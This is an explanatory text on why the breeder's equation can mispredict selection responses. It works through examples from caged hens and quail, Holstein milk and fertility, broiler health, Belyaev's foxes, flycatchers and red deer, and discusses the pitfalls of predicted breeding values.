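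Suppose five unrelated hens share each cage and the trait is eggs per year. Let V_P = 2,000, V_D = 400 and C = −150, and let the selected hens lay 30 eggs more than average. Heritability is 400/2,000 = 0.2, so the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6 eggs. The actual response is

R = 30 × (400 − 4 × 150)/2,000 = −3 eggs

A hen in the next generation gains 6 eggs from her own direct effects, but each of her four cage-mates lowers her output by another 30 × 150/2,000 = 2.25 eggs, or 9 in total.

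Testing hens in single cages would not solve the problem. The breeder would select on direct effects alone, but the harmful indirect effects would still increase because they covary with the direct ones. The harm would show up only when the daughters moved into shared cages.

The invented flock has plenty of heritable variation that could raise egg output. If the variance of indirect breeding values, V_S, is 100, the variance of total breeding values is

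V_T = V_D + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_S = 400 − 1,200 + 1,600 = 800

This is twice V_D. The ratio V_T/V_P, which Bijma and his colleagues call T², is 0.4 here. It can exceed 1 because one hen's genes affect several records. That could explain why, as Muir and colleagues note, the realised heritability in the hen experiment was initially above 1, which is impossible for an ordinary heritability.

Individual selection can use some of this variation if relatives live together. A hen with harmful genes then tends to have sisters that carry the same genes, and their pecking lowers her record. If r is the relatedness between cage-mates, the covariance becomes

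Cov(t_i, z_i) = rV_T + (1 − r)[V_D + (n − 1)C]

With half-sisters as cage-mates, r is 0.25, the covariance is 50 and the response is a gain of 0.75 eggs. With full sisters, the gain is 4.5 eggs. (V_P generally depends on r too, but with these numbers it stays at 2,000.) Selecting whole cages of half-sisters with the same intensity would add about 9 eggs if the non-inherited influences on cage-mates were independent. But group selection keeps or discards entire families together, which increases inbreeding.

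### Estimates from quail and hens

Whether the sign reverses in real birds depends on a covariance that is hard to estimate. In 2005 Muir published estimates for the six-week body weight of Japanese quail kept 16 to a cage. *Associative Effects* puts his values, V_D = 33.7 and C = −5.5, into the formula for unrelated cage-mates. The bracket comes to 33.7 − 15 × 5.5 = −48.8, so selecting the heaviest birds should make the population lighter.

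*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that six generations of selection on direct effects alone produced no clear response in quail weight, though deaths increased by 0.32 per hatch. A second line, which Muir selected on total breeding values, gained 0.52 grams per hatch (standard error 0.25).

Muir and colleagues later revised the estimates to allow for non-genetic influences that birds in a cage share. With V_D = 24.6 and C = −1.2, the bracket is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, which implies a weak gain. Because the formula multiplies C by the number of cage-mates, a small error in C has a large effect in large groups. A C of −1.7 would have made the forecast negative again.

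The researchers' own experiment fitted the revised forecast. They used the same statistical method to select two sets of quail for weight at 43 days, housing one set with half-siblings and the other with birds from different families. Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per "mini-generation" (about a fifth of a full generation) in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in family cages and 8.5% in mixed ones. The researchers recorded birds that died before weighing as zero grams, so part of the gain in average weight reflects better survival.

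For hens, the expected result depends on the population. Ellen and colleagues used published variances to predict the change in survival time when the selected birds or groups are one standard deviation above average:

| Selection method and cage-mates | Purebred hens | Crossbred hens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, unrelated | +9.7 days | −8.1 days |
| Individual, half-sisters | +12.6 days | 0.0 days |
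| Individual, full sisters | +15.5 days | +8.1 days |
| Group, unrelated | +9.6 days | +10.5 days |
| Group, half-sisters | +16.1 days | +17.5 days |
| Group, full sisters | +22.1 days | +24.1 days |

The purebred hens had a positive covariance between direct and indirect effects, so individual selection should work on them even in groups of unrelated birds. In the crossbreds, which farms normally keep, the longest-lived birds tended to shorten the lives of others. Ellen and colleagues find no general pattern across species. In mink, for example, animals that bite more also receive more bites, so selecting the least bitten animals should also reduce biting.

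### Later attempts in poultry and pigs

Bijma's group tried the approach for six generations in an ordinary commercial breeding programme. The candidates lived alone, and the breeders chose among them based on the survival of relatives that had intact beaks and lived in small family cages. Survival data only become available late in a hen's life, so the breeders had to mate most birds before much of the data was in. The expected gains in survival were only 1.3 to 5.0 days per generation.

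The results were noisy. In generations 1, 5 and 6, the line selected for high survival outlived a line selected for low survival by 26 to 29 days. But compared with unselected controls, it lived 13 days longer in generation 1, 12 days less in generation 5 and 19 days longer in generation 6. Ellen and colleagues consider the results, on average, consistent with theory. The results are much less impressive than Muir's, as one would expect from such weak selection.

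Irene Camerlink and colleagues bred from pigs with high or low estimated indirect effects on growth, while keeping direct effects equal. After one generation, the two groups' offspring were predicted to differ in growth by 14 grams per day, but they grew at the same rate. However, offspring in the high group bit ears less and caused less tail damage. The predicted growth difference may have been too small to detect. The researchers also limited harmful behaviour to protect the animals, which could have removed much of the growth difference that biting would have caused.

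The full model is hard to apply on farms because estimating direct and indirect variances separately takes about 250 to 500 groups. Pig farmers also regroup animals during growth, and in a large flock it is unclear which birds affect each other. Breeders can avoid some of these problems by housing each family together and selecting on its overall performance, which includes the indirect effects even if nobody estimates them. Laying-hen companies already do something similar. *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, an article in the trade publication WATTAgNet, reports that they test many groups of each cock's offspring on different farms and in different types of housing, and that survival responds more than any other trait.

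## Dairy cows, broilers and foxes: changes nobody selected for

In the hen cages, one bird's genes affected another bird's trait. Genes also affect several traits of the same animal, so selection on one trait can change others. A breeder may then forecast the selected trait accurately but miss a costly change in another. The best-documented case is the American Holstein dairy cow. Breeders selected Holsteins for milk, and the cows produced much more of it but became harder to get pregnant.

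### Predicting a correlated response

The genetic correlation, r_A, measures how closely the breeding values for two traits go together:

r_A = Cov(a_x, a_y)/(σ_Ax σ_Ay)

Here a_x and a_y are an animal's breeding values for traits x and y, and σ_Ax and σ_Ay are the standard deviations of those breeding values. Breeders estimate r_A by comparing relatives. For example, if the half-sisters of high-yielding cows tend to be infertile, some of the same inherited differences probably affect both milk yield and fertility.

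Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the correlated response from a regression. Suppose the selected parents average i standard deviations above the population for trait x. Their offspring's average breeding value for x then rises by i h_x σ_Ax. The regression of a_y on a_x has a slope of r_A σ_Ay/σ_Ax, so the average breeding value for y changes by i h_x r_A σ_Ay. Since σ_Ay equals h_y σ_Py,

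CR_y = i h_x h_y r_A σ_Py

CR_y is the change in the average of trait y after one generation of selection on trait x. h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of x and y, and σ_Py is the phenotypic standard deviation of y.

VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, provide the values for Holsteins. They measured fertility as days open, the number of days between calving and the next pregnancy, so a higher number means lower fertility. Heritability was 0.264 for milk yield and 0.037 for days open, and the genetic correlation between them was 0.38. The standard deviation was about 75 days in a slightly later set of records. If the selected parents are one standard deviation above average for milk, then

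CR = 1 × 0.51 × 0.19 × 0.38 × 75 ≈ 2.8 days

A delay of 2.8 days per generation is hard to notice on a farm, where individual cows differ by months.

The one-trait breeder's equation, applied to fertility, would give a much smaller number. The correlation between the two traits as measured on the cows was only 0.11, so the selected parents would have about 0.11 × 75 = 8 more days open than average. Multiplying by the heritability of 0.037 gives 0.3 days, about a ninth of the correlated response. When heritability is low, the visible correlation mostly reflects food, disease and management, and is a poor guide to the breeding values.

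The forecast depends heavily on r_A, and estimates of it vary. VanRaden and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.32 between days open and protein yield. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a 2014 American estimate of −0.18 between pregnancy rate and protein yield. Pregnancy rate is almost the same trait as days open with the sign reversed, so using the later value would cut the predicted loss of fertility by nearly half.

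### Milk and fertility in the national records

The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the American genetic evaluations, reports that the average Holstein in recorded herds gave 17,292 pounds of milk a year in 1976 and 28,687 in 2019. It estimates that the 2019 figure would have been 20,488 without genetic improvement. On that estimate, breeding produced 72% of the increase.

*Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, 2016) reports that days open rose by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and attributes about 75% of the rise to genetics. VanRaden and colleagues (2004) attributed only about 40% of the decline in fertility to genetics. The genetic part of the rise was therefore about 28 days on the first estimate and 15 on the second. By the formula, milk yield would have to rise by about five genetic standard deviations to add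 28 days, or by about three to add 15. Both increases are possible over 40 years of strong selection, so the formula doesn't help to choose between the estimates.

The University of Minnesota has kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, alongside a line selected for milk under the same management, which allows a check that does not depend on a statistical model. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and pregnancy rate did not change in the unselected line. In the selected line, milk yield rose and pregnancy rate fell, both almost linearly and at about the national pace. Since management was the same, the main alternative explanation is drift, but drift would match the national trend only by coincidence. Together with the correlation estimated from relatives, the two lines are strong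 evidence that selection for milk lowered fertility.

Breeders began to select indirectly for fertility in 1994, when the national evaluation added productive life, a measure of how long a cow stays in the herd. Its genetic correlation with days open was −0.59. Selecting for productive life as strongly as in the milk example would shorten days open by about 2.3 days per generation. VanRaden and colleagues found that the genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped after 1994, and thought selection for productive life might be the reason.

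Direct selection became possible in February 2003 with the first evaluations for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. One percentage point corresponds to about four days open. The trait entered the main national selection index that August.

Fertility on farms has since improved. In the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*, inseminations per Holstein pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0 over 11 years. Farmers also changed how they managed breeding, for instance by using hormones to synchronise cows' cycles, so the improvement cannot all be credited to genes.

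The official genetic trend was less encouraging until recently. The Bullvine (2020), a dairy-breeding website, reproduces tables comparing Holsteins born in 2015 with those born in 2010. The later cows' average transmitting ability, which is half the breeding value, was higher by 492 pounds for milk and 0.24 points for pregnancy rate. The next five years seemed to undo most of the fertility gain. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025) divides the change between cows born in 2015 and in 2020 as follows, this time using full breeding values:

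| Holsteins, 2015 to 2020 | Observed change | Genetic | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (pounds) | +793 | +1,504 | −711 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate (points) | +0.72 | −0.42 | +1.14 |
| Cow conception rate (points) | +3.2 | +0.9 | +2.3 |

The estimated environmental change is the total change minus the estimated genetic change, so an error in the genetic estimate produces the opposite error in the environmental one. The table gives a reason for caution about these estimates, because pregnancy rate and conception rate (the share of inseminations that succeed) have estimated genetic trends with opposite signs even though the two traits are closely correlated genetically.

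A revised model, in use since August 2026, turned the estimated genetic trend in pregnancy rate upward. The old model assumed that all farmers wait the same fixed time after calving before they inseminate a cow. Where farmers waited longer, days open rose and the model could mistake their decision for worse genes. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes how the new model estimates the waiting period separately for each herd and year, and for first and later lactations. The estimated heritability of pregnancy rate rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. The Council's accompanying *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) attributes the change to better measurement of genetic progress, not to a sudden improvement in the cows' biology.

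An earlier revision by VanRaden, Cole and colleagues had moved the trend the other way, making it more negative. They had raised the assumed repeatability of the trait (how similar a cow's records are from one lactation to the next) from 0.13 to 0.20. The 2026 correction mainly concerns management changes over the past 20 to 25 years, so it gives little reason to doubt the earlier decline. The correction makes it likely that the recovery is partly genetic, though its size remains uncertain.

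### How a selection index works

A selection index combines several traits into one score for ranking animals. In the simplest index, the breeder multiplies each trait's estimated breeding value by the profit from one extra unit of that trait and adds up the results. Suppose a pound of milk is worth $0.10 and a point of pregnancy rate is worth $20. Bull A has estimated values of +1,000 pounds and −2 points, and bull B has +700 pounds and +1 point. Bull A scores $100 − $40 = $60 and bull B scores $70 + $20 = $90, so bull B ranks higher even though bull A's daughters would give more milk.

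If the breeder has only the animals' own measurements, the best weights are

b = P⁻¹Gv

where v lists the economic values, and P and G are the matrices from the multivariate breeder's equation. A measurement gets more weight if it is highly heritable or reveals something about another valuable trait. The breeder can therefore use productive life to improve fertility, or use fertility records to predict which cows will last.

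An index can stop an unwanted correlated response at a surprisingly low cost. Express breeding values for milk, a_m, and fertility, a_f, in genetic standard deviations. With higher values of a_f meaning better fertility, the correlation between them is −0.38. Let the index be

I = a_m + v a_f

Fertility stays constant if its covariance with the index is zero. That covariance is −0.38 + v, so v must be 0.38. The response in milk is then

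i × (1 − 0.38²)/√(1 − 0.38²) = 0.92i

compared with i for selection on milk alone. The breeder gives up about 7.5% of the progress in milk and loses no fertility at all.

This calculation assumes that the breeder knows the breeding values exactly. Fertility is so weakly heritable that VanRaden and colleagues considered evaluations highly reliable only after hundreds of a bull's daughters had records. The less breeders know about fertility, the more milk they must give up to protect it. With no fertility records or other clues, they could stop the decline only by ceasing to select for milk.

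The main American index, Net Merit, estimates lifetime profit in dollars. Since April 2025, daughter pregnancy rate has made up only 2.1% of the index's total emphasis, but the index also includes productive life and other traits correlated with fertility. An index for cows that live mostly on pasture gives pregnancy rate 5.6% of the emphasis.

### Leg and heart disorders in broilers

The growth rate of broilers, chickens bred for meat, has increased almost fivefold in less than half a century, and most of the increase is genetic. Leg and heart disorders have been a persistent problem in fast-growing flocks. Bones and joints may develop abnormally under the rapidly increasing weight. The muscles also need more oxygen than the heart and lungs can easily supply. In some birds, the right side of the heart fails and fluid collects in the abdomen.

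Restricting feed early in life slows growth and tends to reduce both kinds of disorder. It doesn't change the birds' genes, so fast growth itself is probably one cause of the disorders. Genes that speed up growth would then increase the risk of lameness even if they had no direct effect on bone. Birds that grow equally fast can still differ in leg strength, and breeders can select on those differences.

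A correlated response in a disorder can go unnoticed for several generations. Geneticists usually treat such a disorder as if each bird had a normally distributed liability and became ill when its liability exceeded a threshold. In an invented flock, 5% of birds are lame, the heritability is 0.4 for growth and 0.2 for liability to lameness, and the genetic correlation is 0.3. Selection on growth with i = 1 raises average liability by

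CR = 1 × 0.63 × 0.45 × 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

After one generation, 6% of the birds are lame, which most breeders would attribute to chance. After ten generations at the same rate, 21% are lame.

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed many such problems in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. They suggested a common cause: an animal has limited resources, so one bred to put more of them into growth or milk has less left for coping with disease and other stresses. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* applies the same argument to dairy cows and notes that better feeding can postpone this trade-off until resources run short again.

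Limited resources would explain why so many side effects of selection for production are harmful, but breeders cannot use this explanation to predict which trait will suffer or by how much. For that, they would need a measured genetic correlation for each trait, like the one used in the Holstein forecast. A review of undesirable effects cannot show how often selection has no side effects, since breeders have little reason to publish those cases.

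### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. He and his colleagues tested how young foxes reacted to people and bred from the least fearful and least aggressive ones. The foxes became much tamer, and some eventually sought human contact as dogs do.

The researchers also reported changes they had not selected for, including white patches in the coat, floppy ears, curled tails, and altered skull shapes and breeding seasons. Similar features occur in dogs, pigs and other domestic animals, and biologists call the set the domestication syndrome. Many concluded that selection for tameness had produced the other features, which would require a genetic correlation between them and tameness.

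*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes long before Belyaev's experiment. A 1922 photograph in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* shows a fur farmer on Prince Edward Island holding an apparently tame silver fox. Elinor Karlsson, one of the critics, says the supposedly new traits already existed in the population and did not arise within ten generations. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, disputes this, but she accepts that a small share of the farm foxes, less than 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive.

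Other biologists defended the domestication syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also found Lord and colleagues' evaluation of the syndrome inadequate. These objections mainly concern whether the syndrome exists across species, a separate question from what caused the changes in the foxes.

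The foxes' Canadian history rules out the claim that selection for tameness created the traits from nothing, but a genetic correlation is still possible. White patches could have been rare at the start and become common because foxes with them tended to be tamer. To test this, researchers need to know how common each trait was in the founders, and how its frequency changed in the tame line and in an unselected line under the same conditions.

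Even a real increase could have other causes. The breeders may have preferred foxes with floppy ears without meaning to. Inbreeding in a small population can reveal recessive coat colours, which appear only in animals with two copies of a gene variant. Drift can move any heritable trait, and after t generations the standard deviation of the change in its average is roughly

σ_A √(t/N_e)

where N_e is the effective population size. For ten generations and an effective size of 40, that is half a genetic standard deviation. If someone watched 20 unconnected traits, about one of them would be expected to move by more than a whole genetic standard deviation, in one direction or the other, by chance alone. People would probably remember the trait that moved and forget the other 19.

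Replicate lines would help to rule out drift. Researchers can also cross tame foxes with aggressive ones and then breed the offspring with each other. If the grandchildren with white patches are still tamer than their littermates without them, the same genes, or genes that lie close together, probably affect both traits. If the association disappears, it probably arose by chance in the tame line.

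### Where genetic correlations come from

Walsh gives two causes of genetic correlation. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits. In linkage disequilibrium, variants of different genes occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, a variant that raises milk yield and one that lowers fertility may lie next to each other on a chromosome. Selection for milk yield then makes both more common, an effect called hitchhiking.

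A correlation due to linkage disequilibrium fades as reproduction reshuffles the chromosomes. If D is the strength of the association and c is the chance that reshuffling separates the two genes in one generation, then under random mating

D_t = D_0(1 − c)^t

For genes on different chromosomes, the recombination rate c is 0.5, and the association between their alleles halves each generation. For close neighbours with c = 0.01, two thirds of the association remains after 40 generations. Trait correlations caused by pleiotropy do not fade in this way, because the same gene affects both traits.

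Ma and colleagues looked for hitchhiking in the Holstein genome by comparing the unselected Minnesota cows with modern ones. The regions that selection had changed contained 198 genes with known roles in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rate, and this negative relationship was stronger than in the genome as a whole. They interpret this as hitchhiking, but pleiotropic genes would leave much the same pattern. *New composite traits for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait* cites several variants associated with better pregnancy rates and no loss of production, which breeders could favour under either explanation.

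Selection can also change a genetic correlation that is due entirely to pleiotropy. Suppose two genes have equally large effects on traits x and y. One variant of the first gene raises both traits, and one variant of the second raises x but lowers y. Each gene contributes to the variances and the covariance in proportion to 2p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of the variant described. If both frequencies are 0.5, the contributions to the covariance are +0.5 and −0.5, so the genetic correlation is zero.

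A breeder who wants more of both traits will quickly make the first variant common, while the second gives no net advantage. When the first reaches a frequency of 0.9, its contribution drops to 0.18 and

r_A = (0.18 − 0.50)/(0.18 + 0.50) = −0.47

Two traits that were uncorrelated at first are now negatively correlated, because selection has used up most of the variation that improved both. Something similar may have happened at *DGAT1*, the gene with the best-established large effect on milk production. Ma and colleagues found that the frequencies of its variants had changed little since the mid-1980s, apparently because the variant that raises fat yield lowers milk and protein yields.

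Changes on the farm can also alter a genetic correlation. VanRaden and colleagues put the correlation between milk yield and productive life at 0.03, much lower than earlier estimates, and suggested that fertility and health problems might have increased. Farmers had once kept high-yielding cows in the herd longer for their milk, but even a cow with good genes for yield eventually stops giving milk if she cannot get pregnant.

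## Flycatchers and red deer: when the environment raises both trait and fitness

A dairy breeder chooses which bulls become parents, but no one makes that choice in the wild. There, an environmental covariance between a heritable trait and fitness can make the breeder's equation predict a response that does not occur.

### Well-fed birds that lay early

In many bird species, females that lay early in spring raise more young than those that lay late. Laying date is heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts that laying will get earlier each generation. In 1988 Trevor Price, Mark Kirkpatrick and Stevan Arnold built on an idea from Darwin and Ronald Fisher to model why this might not happen. A well-fed female can lay early, and she would also raise more young than a hungry one if both laid on the same day. Early laying is then correlated with raising more young, even if genes for early laying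 bring no advantage.

In the simplest version, a female's laying date is z = z̄ + a + e, where a is her breeding value and e is the effect of her nutritional condition. A well-fed female has a negative e, meaning that she lays early. Suppose fitness depends on condition alone:

w = 1 − ke

Since a and e are unrelated,

S = Cov(z, w) = −kV_E
h²S = −h²kV_E
Cov(a, w) = 0

where V_E is the variance of e. The breeder's equation predicts earlier laying, and the secondary theorem correctly predicts no genetic change.

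Let V_A be 10 and V_E be 30, so that h² is 0.25, and let k be 0.05 per day. Then S is −1.5 days and the predicted response is −0.375 days per generation, or about a week in 20 generations. The true response is zero throughout. Measuring more birds would make the forecast more precise but would not correct it, because the values of h² and S are already correct.

The full model adds a best laying date, θ, which is the same for every female. Hadfield and Reed (2022), in *Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited*, write fitness in a form that, without the costs they add later, is

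W = exp[αn − (z − θ)²/(2ω²)]

Here n is condition, scaled so that a female with one extra unit lays one day earlier. The parameter α is the advantage of good condition in itself, and ω sets how quickly fitness falls as a female's laying date moves away from θ.

Condition alone multiplies a female's number of young by exp(αn). If condition is normally distributed with variance V_n, counting females in proportion to these young raises their average condition by αV_n. Their average laying date is therefore αV_n days earlier than the population's. The genes for laying date stop changing when this weighted average equals θ, which happens when

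z̄ = θ + αV_n

With V_n = 30 and α = 0.05, the average female lays 1.5 days after the best date. S is still −1.5 days, but the population does not evolve. Hungry females lay too late and well-fed females lay too early, and selection on the two groups cancels because well-fed females produce more young.

Hadfield and Reed object that well-fed females have no reason to lay before the best date. When they let the response to condition evolve, it disappears, and the misleading association between laying date and fitness disappears with it. The association persists if the best date is itself earlier for well-fed females, perhaps because they can keep eggs warm in colder weather. Suppose the best date moves by B days per unit of condition, but females move their laying by only b days because adjusting is costly. If all females respond alike, the average laying date differs from the average best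 date by

αV_n(B − b)

With B = −1 and b = −0.8, the average female lays 0.3 days too early instead of too late. S is −1.2 days, so the breeder's equation still wrongly predicts that females will evolve to lay earlier.

Egg-swapping experiments have not settled which version is right. Researchers give parents eggs that are more or less developed than their own, which changes the hatching date. The results suggest that parents do best when their chicks hatch earlier than average, as the 1988 model implies. But parents that receive older eggs also spend less time incubating, and the energy they save could explain the benefit.

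Even a change in the predicted direction may not be a response to selection. Blue tits in Corsica have come to lay their eggs earlier over 40 years. In *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, Biquet (2022) compared forecasts from the breeder's equation and the secondary theorem with the estimated genetic change, and attributed the earlier laying to plasticity, in which the birds adjust to conditions without evolving.

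### Flycatchers on Gotland

Food can have the same effect on chicks. Ornithologists on the Swedish island of Gotland have measured the tarsus, a lower-leg bone, of collared flycatchers (*Ficedula albicollis*) shortly before they leave the nest. The tarsus is nearly full-grown by then, so its length is a convenient measure of body size. Fledglings with longer tarsi are more likely to survive, yet average body size in the population has not increased as expected. Rauno Alatalo and colleagues argued in 1990 that survival was associated with the environmental part of tarsus length, not the inherited part.

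*Phenotypic selection on a heritable size trait revisited* (2001) returned to the question with measurements of more than 23,000 birds over 18 years. The analysis used an animal model, a statistical method from livestock breeding that compares all the relatives in a pedigree at once. It can also include a separate effect for each nest:

z = z̄ + a + c + e

where c is the effect that all the chicks in a nest share. *Phenotypic selection on a heritable size trait revisited* reports that tarsus length was heritable and that shared conditions also had a substantial effect.

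The nest effect can bias both inputs to the breeder's equation. Nestmates share food as well as genes, so a model without c could count the effect of a good food supply as heritability. The animal model largely corrects this, but it does not correct S. Chicks in a well-supplied nest can still have both longer tarsi and better survival, so the forecast can be wrong even when heritability is estimated carefully.

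Body condition, measured as weight relative to skeletal size, gave a different result in the same population. Juha Merilä, Loeske Kruuk and Ben Sheldon reported in *Nature* in 2001 that, over a 20-year study, fledglings in better condition were more likely to survive. Selection seemed to favour both the inherited and environmental parts of condition, yet average condition declined. The estimated average breeding value rose, so they concluded that a worsening environment had hidden a genetic response, a case of cryptic evolution. Environmental covariance alone would not explain the rise, since it would leave breeding values unchanged.

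### Antlers on Rum

Red deer stags on the Scottish island of Rum fight for access to females, and stags with larger antlers father more calves. The University of Edinburgh's *Evolution and Genetics* illustrates this by comparing each stag's average antler weight over his lifetime, corrected for age, with the number of calves he fathered, which was zero for many stags.

Kruuk, Slate and colleagues analysed nearly 30 years of data in *Antler Size in Red Deer* (2002). The heritability of antler mass was 0.33 (standard error 0.12). The selection gradient on antler size was 0.44 (standard error 0.18), meaning that a stag with antlers one standard deviation larger than average would father about 44% more calves than the average stag. Stags with larger antlers fathered more calves even after the researchers corrected for body size.

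With these figures, the breeder's equation predicts a response of 0.33 × 0.44 = 0.15 standard deviations per generation. But female red deer have no antlers, so selection acts only on the fathers and the predicted response should be about half that, or 0.07. If a generation takes eight years, average antler size should have increased by about 0.27 standard deviations in 30 years. Kruuk and her colleagues found no evolutionary response.

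That absence is only weak evidence against the equation. Combining the standard errors of the heritability and the gradient gives the 30-year forecast a standard error of about 0.15, even before allowing for drift, so a true response close to zero would not be very surprising.

Kruuk and colleagues (2002) found no evidence of a positive genetic correlation between antler size and fitness, and stags with high estimated breeding values for antler size did not have more calves. They suggest that nutrition affects both antler growth and success in fights. Well-fed stags would then have large antlers and many calves, but their sons would inherit neither advantage.

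An earlier study of the same deer, *Heritability of fitness in a wild mammal population* (Kruuk, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, 2000), gives some further support. It found no significant heritability of total fitness, and traits more closely associated with fitness tended to be less heritable. A trait can respond to selection only if inherited differences affect fitness.

If antler size causes the differences in breeding success, the genetic standard deviation of relative fitness among stags must be at least 0.44 × √0.33 = 0.25, a variance of about 0.064. But breeding success varies enormously among stags. If the total variance of relative fitness were 3, the genetic part would need to be only 2% of it, and a study could easily miss it.

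Age may explain part of the failed forecast. *Antler size in red deer* (Mittell, Mandaliya and colleagues, 2024) reports that selection on antler size weakens as stags get older, while its genetic variance increases. Multiplying lifetime averages can then overstate the response. Suppose the genetic variance is 0.2 in young stags and 0.4 in old ones, the selection gradients are 0.6 and 0.2, and both ages count equally. The responses at the two ages are 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.10. Multiplying the average variance by the average gradient gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Correcting an error of this size would reduce the predicted response but not remove it.

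### Rausher's test

In 1992 the evolutionary biologist Mark Rausher proposed comparing selection on a trait with selection on its breeding values. The two slopes are

β_z = Cov(z, w)/V_P
β_a = Cov(a, w)/V_A

The breeder's equation predicts a response of V_Aβ_z, while the genetic response is V_Aβ_a. If the trait alone causes the associated differences in fitness, the slopes are equal. When breeding values and environmental effects are unrelated,

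β_z = h²β_a + (1 − h²)β_e

where β_e is the slope of fitness on the environmental part. In the laying-date example, β_a is 0 and β_e is −0.05, so β_z is −0.0375. A biologist who could see the breeding values would know at once that the forecast was wrong.

The test is easiest to apply to plants, because a researcher can grow copies of one genotype in many places. Averaging the copies gives a good estimate of the genotype's value, since differences in soil and shade tend to cancel. Stinchcombe and colleagues analysed an experiment with 50 inbred lines of a morning glory, *Ipomoea hederacea*, grown in a field with 12 replicates. They measured flowering time, plant size in mid-season and at the end, and the number of seeds.

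Flowering a day earlier went with about 10% more seeds, both in line averages and in a full model of the genetic covariances. The slopes for individual plants were very similar, so environmental covariance was probably not a serious problem in this field. The predicted response, based on the genetic covariance with fitness, was for flowering to become 1.2 days earlier in one generation, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 days.

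They also predicted that final size would fall by 8.6 leaves, although direct selection on final size was close to zero. Plants that flowered late tended to have genes for large final size, so selection for early flowering would make the plants smaller. If the researchers had not measured flowering time, β_a for final size would have been misleading about cause, but the secondary theorem's prediction for size would still have been valid.

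### The trouble with predicted breeding values

Researchers studying wild animals cannot raise genetic copies of each animal, so they used the animal model to predict each individual's breeding value from its own measurements and those of its relatives. They could then plot these predictions against fitness, or average them by year to look for evolution. *Explaining stasis* presents such methods, borrowed from animal breeding, and uses the flycatchers and the deer as examples.

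A predicted breeding value is not the true one, and an extreme case shows how much this can matter. For an animal with one measurement and no measured relatives, the best prediction is

â = h²(z − z̄)

This is the animal's own measurement on a smaller scale, so it contains the same mixture of genes and environment. Its covariance with fitness is

Cov(â, w) = h²S

which is the breeder's equation again. In the laying-date example, the supposedly genetic response would be −0.375 days, exactly the false forecast that the test was meant to check. The slope of fitness on â would be −0.15, four times as steep as the slope on laying date itself, although the true slope on breeding values is zero.

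Measurements of relatives improve the predictions, especially if the relatives lived in different conditions. A dairy bull may have hundreds of daughters on many farms, but a wild bird may have only a few measured relatives, some from the same nest, so the prediction for it can still contain a good deal of environmental error.

Erik Postma drew attention to the gap between true and predicted breeding values in 2006, and Jarrod Hadfield showed in 2008 how it affects estimates of selection. Kruuk, Slate and Wilson (2008), in *New Answers for Old Questions*, accept the criticism and report that predictions from typical wild pedigrees can give severely biased estimates of selection on genes. The standard errors are also misleadingly small, because the usual analysis treats each prediction as a known value and ignores that errors in relatives' predictions are correlated.

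Trends in predicted breeding values over time have the same problems. If better food raises the average trait by one unit and the model does not account for differences between years, the average predicted breeding value in the extreme case rises by h² units without any genetic change. Accounting for these differences reduces the problem, but the predictions are still not independent. If the model overestimates one male's breeding value, it will tend to overestimate those of his offspring too, and perhaps those of later generations. A regression of 1,000 predictions on year can therefore make a trend look far more certain than it is. A real genetic trend can also result from drift rather than selection.

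Hadfield and colleagues, including Kruuk and Sheldon, extended the criticism in 2010. One remedy is to generate many sets of breeding values consistent with the data, calculate the trend in each set, and use the spread of those trends as the measure of uncertainty. To estimate selection, researchers can avoid individual predictions by applying the secondary theorem, with fitness as a second trait in the animal model. The standard errors from this approach reflect the uncertainty but are often large. The approach also works poorly for very uneven measures of fitness, such as the number of calves fathered when many stags father none.

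The main conclusion about antlers holds despite the criticism. Kruuk and colleagues (2008) point out that both methods were used in the antler study and both indicated environmental covariance. The likely direction of the bias also supports the conclusion. If good nutrition increases both antler size and breeding success, environmental error in the predicted breeding values should create a spurious positive association with fitness, yet the researchers found no positive association. It remains uncertain how much of the 0.44 gradient came from the environment, because the genetic estimates were imprecise.

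The Gotland results that depend on predicted breeding values are less secure. Environmental effects mixed into the predictions cannot by themselves explain the rise in predicted values for body condition, because they would have made those values fall along with condition. But the rise could look more certain than it was. The effects of genes may also have changed as conditions worsened, and Kruuk and colleagues (2008) warn that such interactions can create a trend in predicted breeding values without evolution. The 2001 tarsus study also used predicted breeding values to divide selection into genetic and environmental parts, so that division needs the same caution. Its evidence that tarsus length is heritable does not depend on individual predictions.

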